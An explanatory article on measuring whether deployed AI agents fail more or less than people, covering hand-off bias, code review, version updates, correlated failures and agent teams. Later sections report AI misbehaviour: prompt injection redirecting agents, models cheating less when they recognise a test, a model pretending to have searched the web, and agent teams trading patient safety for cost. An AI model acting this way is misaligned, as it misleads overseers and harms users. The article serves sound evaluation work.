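In the support company from the first example, the agent failed on 1.5% of the 8,000 easy tickets it kept, and the staff failed on 6% of the 2,000 hard tickets it handed off. To split the misleading gap of −4.5 points, let G be 1 if the agent hands a case off and 0 if it keeps it, and let E stand for an average. Then

E[Y(AI) | G = 0] − E[Y(human) | G = 1] = {E[Y(AI) | G = 0] − E[Y(human) | G = 0]} + {E[Y(human) | G = 0] − E[Y(human) | G = 1]}

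−4.5 = (1.5 − 1.0) + (1.0 − 6.0) = 0.5 − 5.0

The first term is the agent's true effect on the cases it kept. The second is the difference in failure rate between kept and handed-off cases when people handle both. Both terms depend on the same unknown, the rate at which people would have failed on the kept cases (1% here), so an evaluator who finds that rate can calculate both.

| Remedy | What it estimates |
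|---|---|
| Total failures before and after | The first term times the share of cases kept, plus any change in how well people handle the rest |
| Past human results on cases the agent would now keep | The unknown 1%, and so both terms |
| A random share of keepable cases sent to people | The same, with today's staff and cases |
| Cases just above and below the hand-off threshold | The first term, for borderline cases only |

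### Counting the whole operation

The simplest remedy ignores who finished each case and counts all failures among all cases received. In the example, the total rises from 200 to 240. In general,

change in total failure rate = P(G = 0) × agent's effect on kept cases + P(G = 1) × change in people's failure rate on handed-off cases

which here is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.4 points. Dividing by 0.8 recovers the agent's effect of 0.5 points, but only if people do as well on the hard tickets as they did before. Suppose the staff now have more time for each hard ticket and fail on 4% of them instead of 6%. The total falls back to 200, because their 40 fewer failures offset the agent's 40 extra ones. That total is the right figure for deciding whether to keep the whole arrangement, though it says little about the agent.

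Something like this happened in the Taobao experiment, where Wang and colleagues found that deploying the agent shortened the average chat by 3.2%. Across all chats, it had no significant effect on customers' ratings or on how many customers came back within seven days about the same problem. But ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale for chats that were suitable for the agent, and rose by 0.09 for the rest, which people handled alone. Suitable chats were such a small share of the total that the drop barely affected the average rating. The same drop would affect the average far more if the agent took half of all chats.

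Total failures vary by chance, and they can also change for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as a new product or a busy season. With one month of data before the agent's introduction and one month after, the 95% confidence interval for the 40 extra failures runs from about −1 to 81. Three months before and three after would give 120 extra failures, with an interval from about 49 to 191. If the company introduces the agent team by team, it can compare teams that have the agent with teams that don't over the same months. It should also count each request once, from the first message to the last. Otherwise, when the agent wrongly closes a ticket and the customer reopens it, the company may record a success for the agent and a failure for the person who takes over.

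### Finding out how people would do on the kept cases

Staff handled every ticket before the agent was introduced, so an evaluator can apply the agent's hand-off rule to the old tickets and see how often staff failed on the ones the agent would have kept. This doesn't work if the agent hands off tickets mid-conversation, because an old transcript can't show how the customer would have reacted to the agent.

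Wang and colleagues matched each of the 3,874 chats that the agent finished alone to a similar chat handled by a person, using twelve features of the chat, the customer and the worker. The agent's chats were 64.6% shorter, with no detectable difference in repeat contacts, but customers rated them 0.86 points lower. The comparison probably still favors the agent, because only its chats had been selected for going smoothly. Analyzing all the suitable chats together, whoever finished them, avoids this problem.

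Old records also go out of date. A company can instead send its staff a random tenth of the tickets the agent decides to keep, choosing them after that decision and before the agent replies. In a month, people would fail on about 8 of 800 such tickets and the agent on about 108 of the other 7,200. The confidence interval for the agent's effect on the failure rate would run from −0.2 to 1.2 percentage points, which is too wide to show whether the agent does worse than people. After a year, it would run from about 0.3 to 0.7, which would show that the agent fails more often on these tickets.

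### Comparing cases at the hand-off threshold

Some systems give each case a score for how likely a person is to do better than the AI, and hand off every case at or above a fixed threshold. Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, point out that cases just below and just above the threshold should be nearly alike, although the AI decides the first group and people decide the second. Economists call a comparison of this kind a regression discontinuity design. For a support agent, it would go as follows:

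1. Record each case's score, and the threshold in force, at the moment of the decision.
2. Take the cases within a narrow band of scores on either side.
3. Fit a line to the failure rates on each side, giving the most weight to the cases nearest the threshold.
4. Extend both lines to the threshold and subtract the people's value from the agent's.

If K is the score and c is the threshold, the result estimates E[Y(AI) − Y(human) | K = c]. For example, if the failure rate at the threshold is 4% on the agent's line and 3% on the people's line, the agent causes one extra failure per 100 borderline cases.

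This assumes continuity, meaning that neither party's failure rate would jump at the threshold if that party handled the cases on both sides. Palomba and colleagues note that data can disprove this assumption but never confirm it. The evaluator can count the cases in narrow slices of the score, since a pile-up on one side of the threshold suggests that somebody is steering cases across. Recorded features, such as the product or the customer's history, should not jump at the threshold either. The evaluator can also check that failure rates don't jump at made-up thresholds, and repeat the estimate with wider and narrower bands. If supervisors sometimes take over cases below the threshold, the evaluator should still group cases by score, and divide the jump in the failure rate by the jump in the share of cases that people handle.

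The estimate applies only to borderline cases because the agent keeps the low-scoring ones, which leaves no human results to compare. In the example, the agent raises the failure rate by 1 percentage point at the threshold, but by an average of 0.5 points across the 8,000 tickets it keeps. Applying the borderline figure to all of those tickets would predict 80 extra failures instead of 40.

A result of zero is especially easy to misread, because if a company has tuned its threshold to minimise total errors, the agent and the staff should be about equally good there, even if the agent is much better on cases well below it. In Palomba and colleagues' artificial data, the combined system was most accurate when the model kept between 40% and 50% of cases, and at those thresholds the model and people did not differ significantly in accuracy. When the model kept only 20%, it was 36 percentage points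 more accurate than people at the threshold, and when it kept 60%, people were 49 points more accurate. The comparison is therefore a good way to decide whether to move the threshold, but not to judge the agent as a whole.

It also needs a lot of data. On four real datasets, most of the researchers' estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero, partly because the test sets were small. With 400 support tickets on each side, the interval for the 1-point difference would run from about −1.5 to 3.5 points, even without the uncertainty from fitting lines. And an agent that decides in words whether to ask for help may have no score to use.

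When an AI can give an answer without acting on it, as in content moderation, the evaluator can also run it silently on the cases it handed off. This measures whether the hand-offs help, not whether the agent is safe on the cases it keeps. In the support example, the hand-offs avoid 80 failures a month. The benefit can be uneven. In chest X-ray data, Palomba and colleagues found that when the model kept 80% of cases, handing off the rest raised accuracy on male patients by 26 points, while the gain for female patients was smaller and not statistically significant. In a dataset of galaxy images, handing off cases made results worse in most of the settings they tried.

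### How hand-offs change the people who receive them

So far, people's results on a given case have not depended on how the case reached them. In practice they often do. The workers at Taobao who had an agent switched away less often from the chats they handled alone, which may explain the better ratings. The chats they took over from the agent went less well when the hand-off came late:

| Reason for the hand-off | Chat length | Repeat contacts | Rating |
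|---|---|---|---|
| Problem beyond the agent | +19.1% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Supervisor's own judgment | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| Customer already annoyed | +40.8% | +6 points | −0.93 |

These comparisons are all with matched chats that people handled throughout. After taking over from an agent that had annoyed the customer, workers also replied more slowly, sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions than after other hand-offs. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers put in less effort because the chat seemed beyond rescue. Case mix again explains part of the gap, since some of those customers would have become annoyed with anyone. But a company that blames its staff for these chats may be blaming them for problems the agent caused before the hand-off.

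People may also lose practice. Wang and colleagues raise the risk of skill erosion for workers who only supervise, although a 17-day experiment was too short to measure it. Lost practice would distort the human baseline. If the staff's failure rate on easy tickets rose from 1% to 1.5% because they seldom saw one, the agent would appear to have caught up with them without improving. The company should keep the original 1% on file and report how the agent compares with both the original and current rates.

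The hand-off itself can also influence the person's decision. Evaluators often estimate how a hand-off rule would perform by combining old AI predictions with decisions that people made without AI. This assumes that people who know the AI has abstained decide as they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption on 259 clinicians from nine US states. In an online survey, each clinician chose treatments for nine patients drawn from 45 real cases of acute respiratory failure. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive lung disease, any combination of these or none, and each condition had its own treatment.

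The clinicians treated the first three patients without AI. For the other six patients, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see the AI's predictions for all three conditions. The remaining 134 saw only some of the predictions, and a message saying that the model "defers to you" replaced the others. The researchers had used the true diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction and a few correct ones, so about 11% of the hidden predictions were correct. The results below cover only the conditions whose predictions the researchers hid from the second group.

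| | No AI | AI's predictions shown | AI abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Abstaining was better overall than showing mostly wrong predictions, and it brought unneeded treatments back to the level without AI. But clinicians missed 42% of needed treatments when the AI abstained, compared with 31% without AI, a statistically significant increase. Overall accuracy also fell, from 62% to 55%, but that change was not statistically significant. The clinicians had all confirmed beforehand that an abstention expressed no opinion about the patient. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may still have taken it to mean that the condition was absent, or paid more attention to the conditions the AI did mention.

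This could mean that a hospital misses 11 more of every 100 needed treatments for handed-off conditions than a simulation based on unaided doctors would predict. The rise was 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool at work and only 2 among those who had, so experience may help. But the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the researchers did not test the difference. The survey put no real patients at risk. Tiredness could also explain part of the change, because the cases without AI always came first. The effect is still large enough that an evaluator should measure people's performance on real hand-offs. Where it is safe, a company could pick a random half of handed-off cases and tell staff only in those that the agent abstained.

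### When people screen the agent's work

With code, a person usually filters the agent's work instead. The agent proposes a change, and a reviewer decides whether to merge it into the program. A fault can show up in production only if somebody merged the change, so the defect records are selectively labelled, and the reviewer has the same role as the loan officer.

Suppose an agent and a group of programmers each propose 1,000 changes, and the reviewers are wary of the agent.

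| | Proposed | Faulty | Merged | Faulty among merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 500 | 20 (4.0%) |
| Programmers | 1,000 | 60 (6%) | 900 | 40 (4.4%) |

The agent's merged code was slightly cleaner, although its proposals were faulty more than three times as often. A manager who looked only at the last column might let the agent merge its own work, and would then get 200 faults instead of 20.

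Reviewers do seem to treat agents' changes differently from people's. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that open-source projects accepted 83.8% of agents' changes and 91.0% of people's. For changes meant to make programs faster, *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) found rates of 57% and 65%. The 4-point gap that Barrak and colleagues found within projects was for changes that didn't disclose the agent's involvement. For changes that did, the gap was 10.4 points. Reviewers may distrust changes they know involved an agent, or developers may disclose agents' involvement on different kinds of work.

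A refusal is weak evidence that the code was bad. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) summarises work by Peralta and co-authors, who read a sample of agents' changes and attributed only 35.7% of the refusals to the agent's failure to do the task. A change can also be accepted without any outside judgment. In the projects covered by *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), someone other than the author approved 35% of agents' changes and 53% of people's. Nearly all the approved changes were merged, whether they came from agents or people. Of the unapproved changes, 12% of the agents' were merged, compared with 61% of the people's, mostly because the human authors merged their own. These figures imply overall merge rates of about 41% for agents and 80% for people, and more than half of that gap comes from changes that nobody else had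 approved.

The reviewer may also be another agent. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 58% of the agents' changes with a recorded review had been reviewed only by other agents, which may share the author's blind spots, and 8% only by people. For human changes, 53% had been reviewed only by agents and 25% only by people. Maintainers may read code without leaving a comment, so these records understate human checking.

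### Faults after merging

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) followed merged changes for 90 days to see whether they were reverted, or undone. The last column below is the revert rate multiplied by the share of changes merged, which is the failure rate used elsewhere for loans and bail.

| Author | Changes opened | Merged | Reverts per merged change | Reverts per opened change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
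| People | 4,027 | 76% | 11.5% | 8.8% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 54% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43% | 12.5% | 5.4% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65% | 11.4% | 7.4% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59% | 10.5% | 6.2% |
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 83% | 6.1% | 5.0% |

Devin looks worse than people per merged change and slightly better per opened change. Users of the software care about the rate per merged change. The rate per opened change describes the agent and its reviewers together, and leaves out the time wasted on refused changes. Neither rate describes the agent's unreviewed code. Depending on how many of the refused changes would have been reverted, from none to all, the revert rate without review could be anywhere from 8% to 54% for Devin and from 9% to 32% for people. The ranges overlap, so these records don't show which would be worse.

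The revert rates are uncertain. Kraishan searched for messages about reverts to the file each change had altered most, so some of those reverts may have undone someone else's work. The human changes also came from only 810 of the 2,807 projects. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, counted reverts of individual commits, the smaller saved steps that make up a change, and found much lower rates. Claude Code's commits were reverted 1.1% of the time, against 1.6% for people in the same projects. Another agent, OpenHands, did worse than people, at 1.38% against 1.03%.

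They also show how easily agents' work can be miscounted as human. Searching for the agent's own account, a common way to detect AI code, found only 3.3% of the 850,157 Claude Code commits that their combined methods identified, and some agents leave almost no trace. If unmarked agent code resembles marked agent code, counting it as human makes human and agent code look more alike than they are.

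Studies that looked for faults rather than reverts disagree. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) used an AI judge, which they checked against human labels, to find later changes that repaired a specific earlier one. Within 30 days, 3.68% of agents' merged changes needed such a repair, compared with 2.34% of people's. Within the same projects, the odds were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged changes by agents with the same number by people and found that agents' changes were about as likely to introduce a bug, or slightly less likely. But the tool they used to trace bugs had a precision of 0.39 in an earlier test, so about six in ten of the changes it flagged had not introduced the bug, and errors on that scale can hide a real difference.

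The repair study has the better measure of faults, so the agents' merged code probably did need somewhat more fixing. That may not mean it did more harm. The agent that wrote the code also wrote 69.6% of the repairs to it, and easy repairs may lead developers to fix small faults they would once have left alone. The study's code, like Kraishan's, also dates from December 2024 to July 2025, and today's agents are far more capable.

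Refused code, unlike a refused loan, still exists and can be tested. An evaluator can take a random sample of refused changes from both agents and people, and apply each one to a copy of the project as it stood at the time. Engineers who don't know who wrote the code can then look for faults and run the tests that the project's maintainers added later. Some faults appear only in real use, so this method will undercount them. But a company that wants to stop reviewing its agent's code needs to estimate the faults in the code its reviewers now refuse, and it can't do that from merged changes alone.

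## What else changes when the AI is a deployed agent

A court has many judges, and each decides a case once, with a yes or a no. A deployed agent differs in four ways, and each difference breaks an assumption behind the earlier methods. The agent is one system running in many copies, it may take dozens of actions on a task, its supplier may change it overnight, and customers learn how it behaves.

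### One agent has one threshold

The marginal failure rate and contraction both require decision makers who differ in leniency, but copies of one agent are equally lenient. If two copies approve 80.1% and 79.9% of their cases, the gap is due to chance, and dividing by it gives a meaningless number. This matters most when the company is considering a more lenient version, because nobody has approved the cases that version would add. Matching also fails, because a fixed threshold leaves no overlap between approved and refused cases.

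The best fix is to vary the approval limit deliberately. Suppose a lender's agent estimates the default risk of 10,000 applications a month and approves those below 10%. For a random 5% of applications, the lender raises the limit to 12%. If 4% of applicants score between the two limits, this adds about 20 loans a month, or 240 a year. If 36 of them default, the default rate just above the old limit is 15%, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 20%. The agent had predicted about 11%, so its estimates are probably too low in that range, and raising the limit permanently would cost the lender more than those estimates imply.

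This works better than comparing lenient and strict people. If ordinary software applies the limit after the agent has scored the case, anyone who passes the 10% limit also passes the 12% limit, so monotonicity holds by design. An agent that reads the limit in its instructions might change its scores. The lender can also save everything the agent saw, whereas a loan officer's impressions are lost.

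The variation provides no evidence about applicants far above the limit, and it compares the agent only with itself, so the lender still needs people's results for a human baseline. An agent that decides in words may have no score to vary. The company can instead vary the agent's spending limit or instructions, but two sets of instructions may rank cases differently, so the company would need to check monotonicity again.

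### Long tasks leave the human record behind

Old loan records can show how an AI would have done at approving or refusing loans, because people approved some and refused others. An agent that fixes a billing fault might take 50 actions, each depending on the last. To estimate its failure rate from records of people's work, an evaluator needs cases where a person happened to do what the agent would have done at every step.

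Suppose a person's next action matches the agent's 90% of the time, and in 1% of steps the agent would do something no person ever does, such as writing a script that edits every account at once. The table assumes these chances are the same at each step.

| Steps in the task | Usable records out of 10,000 | Agent's runs that include an action no person took |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,000 | 1% |
| 10 | 3,487 | 10% |
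| 20 | 1,216 | 18% |
| 50 | 52 | 39% |
| 100 | Fewer than 1 | 63% |

The middle column is 10,000 × 0.9^T for a task of T steps. If the true failure rate is 2%, the 52 usable records at 50 steps would contain about one failure, which is compatible with any rate from nearly zero to about 10%. More records would narrow that range, but they would not help with the last column, because no human record shows how those runs would have ended. The worst-case bounds on the agent's failure rate at 50 steps are therefore at least 39 percentage points wide. An evaluator using a more elaborate reweighting method can detect the same problem by checking whether a few records have most of the weight.

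Comparing finished tasks is usually better than trying to match individual actions. The agent works through each task from the start in a copy of the real system, people do a random sample of the same tasks, and reviewers judge the results without knowing who produced them. The comparison should be per task, because an agent that makes a harmful mistake in only 1 of every 1,000 actions will still make at least one in 18% of 200-action tasks.

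Copying the system is often difficult, so OpenAI has tried a simpler method. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real conversations with an earlier model, cut them off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. They compared the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies with the rates after release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, for a fault in which the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2. Differences between the simulated and real environments caused most of the largest errors.

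For coding agents, Williams and colleagues used a second model to imitate the replies of outside tools. This model was given the original run, the code as it stood at the time, past tool replies and read-only network access, and it produced steps that another model could not tell from real ones. But each test still starts from a point the old model had reached. If the new agent would have made mistakes by step 10, a test that starts at step 40 of a run where the old model avoided them won't show it.

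Harm can also come from a series of steps that each look acceptable. OpenAI says it paused internal use of a long-running model after such incidents, then rebuilt its safeguards to monitor whole sequences of actions. It also recommends that tests run for as long as real tasks do.

### Which old data still count after an update

Pooling an agent's results assumes that one system produced them. Suppose version 1 failed on 90 of 9,000 cases and version 2, which replaced it, has failed on 20 of 1,000. The pooled failure rate is 1.1%, below the clerks' 1.5%, but the rate for the version now in use is 2%. Even so, 1,000 cases are too few to be sure that version 2 is worse than the clerks. An evaluator can spot this problem by plotting failures by version and date.

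When a loan agent is updated, the evaluator can still use much of the old record by rerunning past applications through the new version. Outcomes are missing only for applicants whom the old version rejected and the new one approves. This doesn't work for support chats, because the customer's messages depend on the agent's replies, so the evaluator has to give the old data less weight.

The discount depends on how much updates usually change the failure rate. If p is the failure rate, n the number of old cases and τ the typical size of a change between versions, the old cases are worth about

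1 / (1/n + τ² / (p(1 − p)))

new ones. With a failure rate of 1% and typical changes of 0.5 percentage points, 9,000 old cases are worth about 380 new ones, and a million would be worth fewer than 400. If updates typically change the rate by only 0.1 points, the 9,000 are worth about 4,700. The evaluator can estimate τ from earlier updates, though a company with two or three of them will have only a rough idea.

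OpenAI's data suggest that earlier models' records often predict a new model's behaviour fairly well but occasionally do so very poorly. When Williams and colleagues forecast GPT-5.4's misbehaviour, assuming that rates had not changed since the previous model worked about as well on average as their simulation. But the simulation was better for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates had changed by at least half. The calculator fault first appeared with GPT-5.1, so nobody could have estimated its rate from earlier models' records.

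Rates also varied while a single model was in use, and the typical variation was larger than the typical change from one model to the next. Changes to the model's standing instructions may explain some of this variation. An evaluator should therefore treat an agent with new instructions, tools or permissions as a new version, and should prefer recent data even when the version number is the same.

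The cleanest way to check an update is to keep the old version running on a random share of cases for a few weeks, so that both versions handle a similar mix of customers. This won't reveal rare harms, because each new version needs its own long run of cases without an error, and some suppliers may release updates too quickly for that.

### When copies fail together

Most of the confidence intervals so far assume that one failure makes another no more likely. That is roughly true of separate people, but copies of an agent have the same blind spots and instructions. If ρ is the correlation between failures on any two cases, n cases carry as much information as

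n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 10,000 cases and a correlation of only 0.01, this effective sample size is about 99. If the agent failed on 2% of them, the usual 95% interval extends 0.3 percentage points on either side, and the correct one extends about 2.8. Adding cases hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is 100.

Shared errors also affect the harm itself. For example, clerks and an agent might each handle 1,000 requests a day and average 10 failures. The clerks' failures are independent. The agent normally has 5, but on one day in 100 something such as a redesigned form confuses every copy, and about half of the requests fail.

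| | Failures on a normal day | Failures on a day with a shared fault | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Agent | 5 | 505 | 10 |

The agent will have more than 500 failures in a day three or four times a year. The clerks will almost never have such a day. Whether that makes the agent worse depends on the harm. A shop can apologise to 505 customers, but a hospital that can treat 10 patients harmed by a wrong prescription may be unable to treat 505. However, 505 identical failures are easier to notice and fix than 505 different ones. A one-month trial would probably mislead the evaluator whether or not it included a bad day. It has a 74% chance of including none, in which case the agent looks twice as safe as the clerks.

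Copies of a model can make many of the same errors when they answer the same question. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found an error correlation of 0.679 between runs of the same model, which made ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Using different models lowered the correlation to 0.396, but ten forecasters were still equivalent to only about 2.2 independent ones. The correlation should be much lower between copies that handle different customers' requests, so these figures don't apply directly to them.

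*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) adds that any such figure depends on which models and questions are sampled and on how "independent" is defined. Some questions are hard for everybody, and clerks who learned from the same faulty manual also share errors, so an evaluator should estimate the error correlation for both the agent and the people.

A simple way to check whether failures are independent is to compare the variance in the daily failure count with what chance alone would produce. With an average of 10 independent failures a day, the variance should be about 10. If it is 30, the evaluator should divide the number of cases by three. Cases can also be grouped in other ways, since a fault might be tied to a product, a software tool or a type of customer instead of a day.

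This estimate can reflect only faults that have already happened. The company can look for others in a test system by changing a form, breaking a tool or giving every copy the same wrong price list. Running the agent several times and taking a majority vote is a weaker safeguard. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) distinguishes errors caused by a model's internal randomness from those caused by gaps in its training data, and proves that a learning method cannot in general make the second kind independent. Sending some cases to people or to a different model limits how many cases can fail at once.

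Copies of an AI agent can cause harm only by acting alike, without any of them making an obvious mistake. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini chose between two roads every day. When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded, the average journey took 64 minutes, close to the best possible 60. When the researchers added a warning that many drivers might switch to that road, about 96% of the copies took the other one. The average journey rose to 95 minutes, although any copy on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Groups of 20 people who received the same message and warning split almost evenly between the roads.

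The average rate at which agents make each choice can hide a problem that arises when they work as a group. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) gave groups of nine agents random numbers to help them divide requests between two services. In two of the models tested, agents chose each service about equally often whether the members of a group got the same number or different ones. But groups whose members got the same number completed fewer requests, a difference that an evaluator testing one agent at a time would not have seen.

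### Users and attackers adapt

The earlier comparisons assume that the same people would send the same requests whether a human or an agent decides. But once an agent is in use, people learn what it does. Ezaki and colleagues also put people and agents on the same roads, and the people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's 44. Testing people alone or agents alone would not have revealed this difference, and the overall average would have hidden which group had the longer journeys.

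Fraudsters have more reason to learn how to fool an agent than a human refund clerk, because a message that fools one copy of the agent will probably fool the others, while a story that fools one clerk may not fool the next. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* gives the example of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that redirects an agent, perhaps to reveal private information or make a purchase. Nobody has a reason to send such messages before launch, so a silent trial on ordinary requests will contain few or none.

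Rising failures in an unchanged agent are a warning sign that its cases may have changed. The company can check by rerunning the agent every week on a fixed set of old cases. If failures rise among new cases but not among the old ones, the cases have changed. The company can then check whether the new failures share a phrase, a file type or a group of accounts, which would suggest an attack. It should also pay specialists to attack the agent before and after launch, though their success rate won't predict how often real attackers will try.

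To measure the harm, the company can randomly assign some customers to human clerks instead of the agent for several months. It should assign customers rather than requests, because otherwise a fraudster turned down by a clerk could keep trying until they reached the agent. It should compare total losses in the two groups rather than failures per request, because an agent that is easy to fool may attract more fraud.

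This comparison can still mislead. If fraudsters assigned to a clerk open new accounts until they reach the agent, the clerks will look better than they would if they handled everyone. Attackers also keep learning after the trial ends, so a trial with a good result needs to be repeated.

### When the agent recognises a test

A test or silent trial predicts real use only if the agent behaves the same way in both. Today's models can often distinguish tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to sort 746 transcripts into the two categories. Their AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and each company's newest model scored highest in its family. Ordinary safety tests are especially easy to recognise. In Williams and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real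 conversations.

Evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether AI agents behave differently when they recognise a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, by two OpenAI researchers (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in tests than in comparable real use, so the tests made them look less safe than they were. Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them what it measured shifted results substantially, in one direction when the stated objective was correct and in the opposite direction when it was incorrect.

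Other results point the opposite way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) tested whether Anthropic's models would cheat when tempted. Adding one line that described the setting as a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The earlier Fable 5.1's cheating fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The line also hinted at what the test measured, so the result may fit Hsu and Arnesen's finding about objectives.

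In *SayDo* (2026), a set of tests in which models control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it mentioned a possible test in its reasoning and 39% of the others. This comparison wasn't randomized, so the episodes where the model suspected a test may have had more obvious dangers. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was probably in a simulation and that refusing might be correct, then did the dangerous task anyway.

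If the 15-point difference were real, its importance would depend on how often the model suspected it was being tested. If it suspected a test in 10% of episodes, the test would show an unsafe rate of 37.5%, close to the 39% expected in real use. If it suspected a test in 90% of episodes, the rate would be 25.5%. Developers should therefore report both how often a model suspects a test and how much this changes its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) says that Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 gives something like the first figure, 43% of audit transcripts, but says little or nothing about the size or direction of the effect. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator who declined to give any verdict on another model's alignment because that model mentioned being tested so often.

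The best way to keep an agent from recognising a test is to build the test from real work. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 continue real conversations, it showed signs of recognising a test at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in actual use. A silent trial has the same advantage if the agent's tools respond as they would in real use. A refund agent that never gets a confirmation of payment may work out that its decisions have no effect.

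The evaluator can also add a line about testing to a random half of the cases and see whether the failure rate changes. An unchanged rate is some reassurance, but the other half may have looked like a test as well. After launch, reviewers should apply the same scoring rules to a random sample of real work and publish the gap between forecast and result. The gap may differ in the next version, as the two versions of Fable suggest. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, also warns that a safety claim can mislead unless it specifies which kind of awareness the developer measured.

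### Teams of agents

A good result for one agent doesn't establish that several will be safe together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested single Claude agents and teams of nine, each with a manager and eight programmers running on the same model, on software tasks. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. But catching 95% would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between safety and money.

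| Model | Change in share of sepsis cases caught, team compared with single agent |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | −59 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 point |

The most capable model had the largest gap on this task but the smallest on a second one, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. It lost 3 points there, while the others lost 12 to 17. An evaluator therefore can't use a team's result on one task to predict its result on another.

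Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the program and were less likely to test the whole program on real data or to fix harm when they found it. Differences in testing, and in discovering and fixing harm, accounted for 84% of the estimated gap. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because the researchers did not assign those behaviours at random and used an AI model to identify them from transcripts. On the news task, the same behaviours clearly explained part of the gap for only one model.

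Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, one agent responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any part of it. With both, teams caught about as many sepsis cases as single agents did. On the news task, the remedy closed only part of the gap for Opus 4.6.

In those teams, all the agents worked towards the same goals. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) examines teams whose agents each served a different user while sharing a budget, a calendar, an order or a queue. In all four settings, the teams met the group's needs less well than a single agent that served everyone, though meeting those needs is not always a matter of safety.

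The clinic is the closest to a safety test. Urgent patients needed appointments on a full calendar, so the agents had to move routine patients and rebook them. When the facts about a patient's urgency arrived over several calls, teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents succeeded in 56.9% of cases, while the single agent succeeded in 92.6%. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 70.2% and 84.6%. For 80% of the patients whom Opus 5's teams failed, some agent had every relevant fact by the end, so missing information was usually not the reason. In the shared-budget setting, agents in larger teams also left more of the work to others. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

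Clear instructions solved much of the clinic problem. When the researchers told every agent to book urgent patients the same day, act on facts from any caller, and finish the booking before ending the call, Opus 5's success rate across all the clinic scenarios rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. In the shared-budget setting, adding a team lead helped. Each fix was specific to its setting, so a company can't assume it will work in another.

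An evaluator should therefore test the team in the form the company will deploy, with the same number of agents, roles and ways of communicating. Each complete run counts as one observation, however many decisions it contains. The human baseline should also be a team, since people leave problems for colleagues too. Neither study included a human team, so the gaps they found are between teams of agents and single agents. A human team might do better or worse than either.
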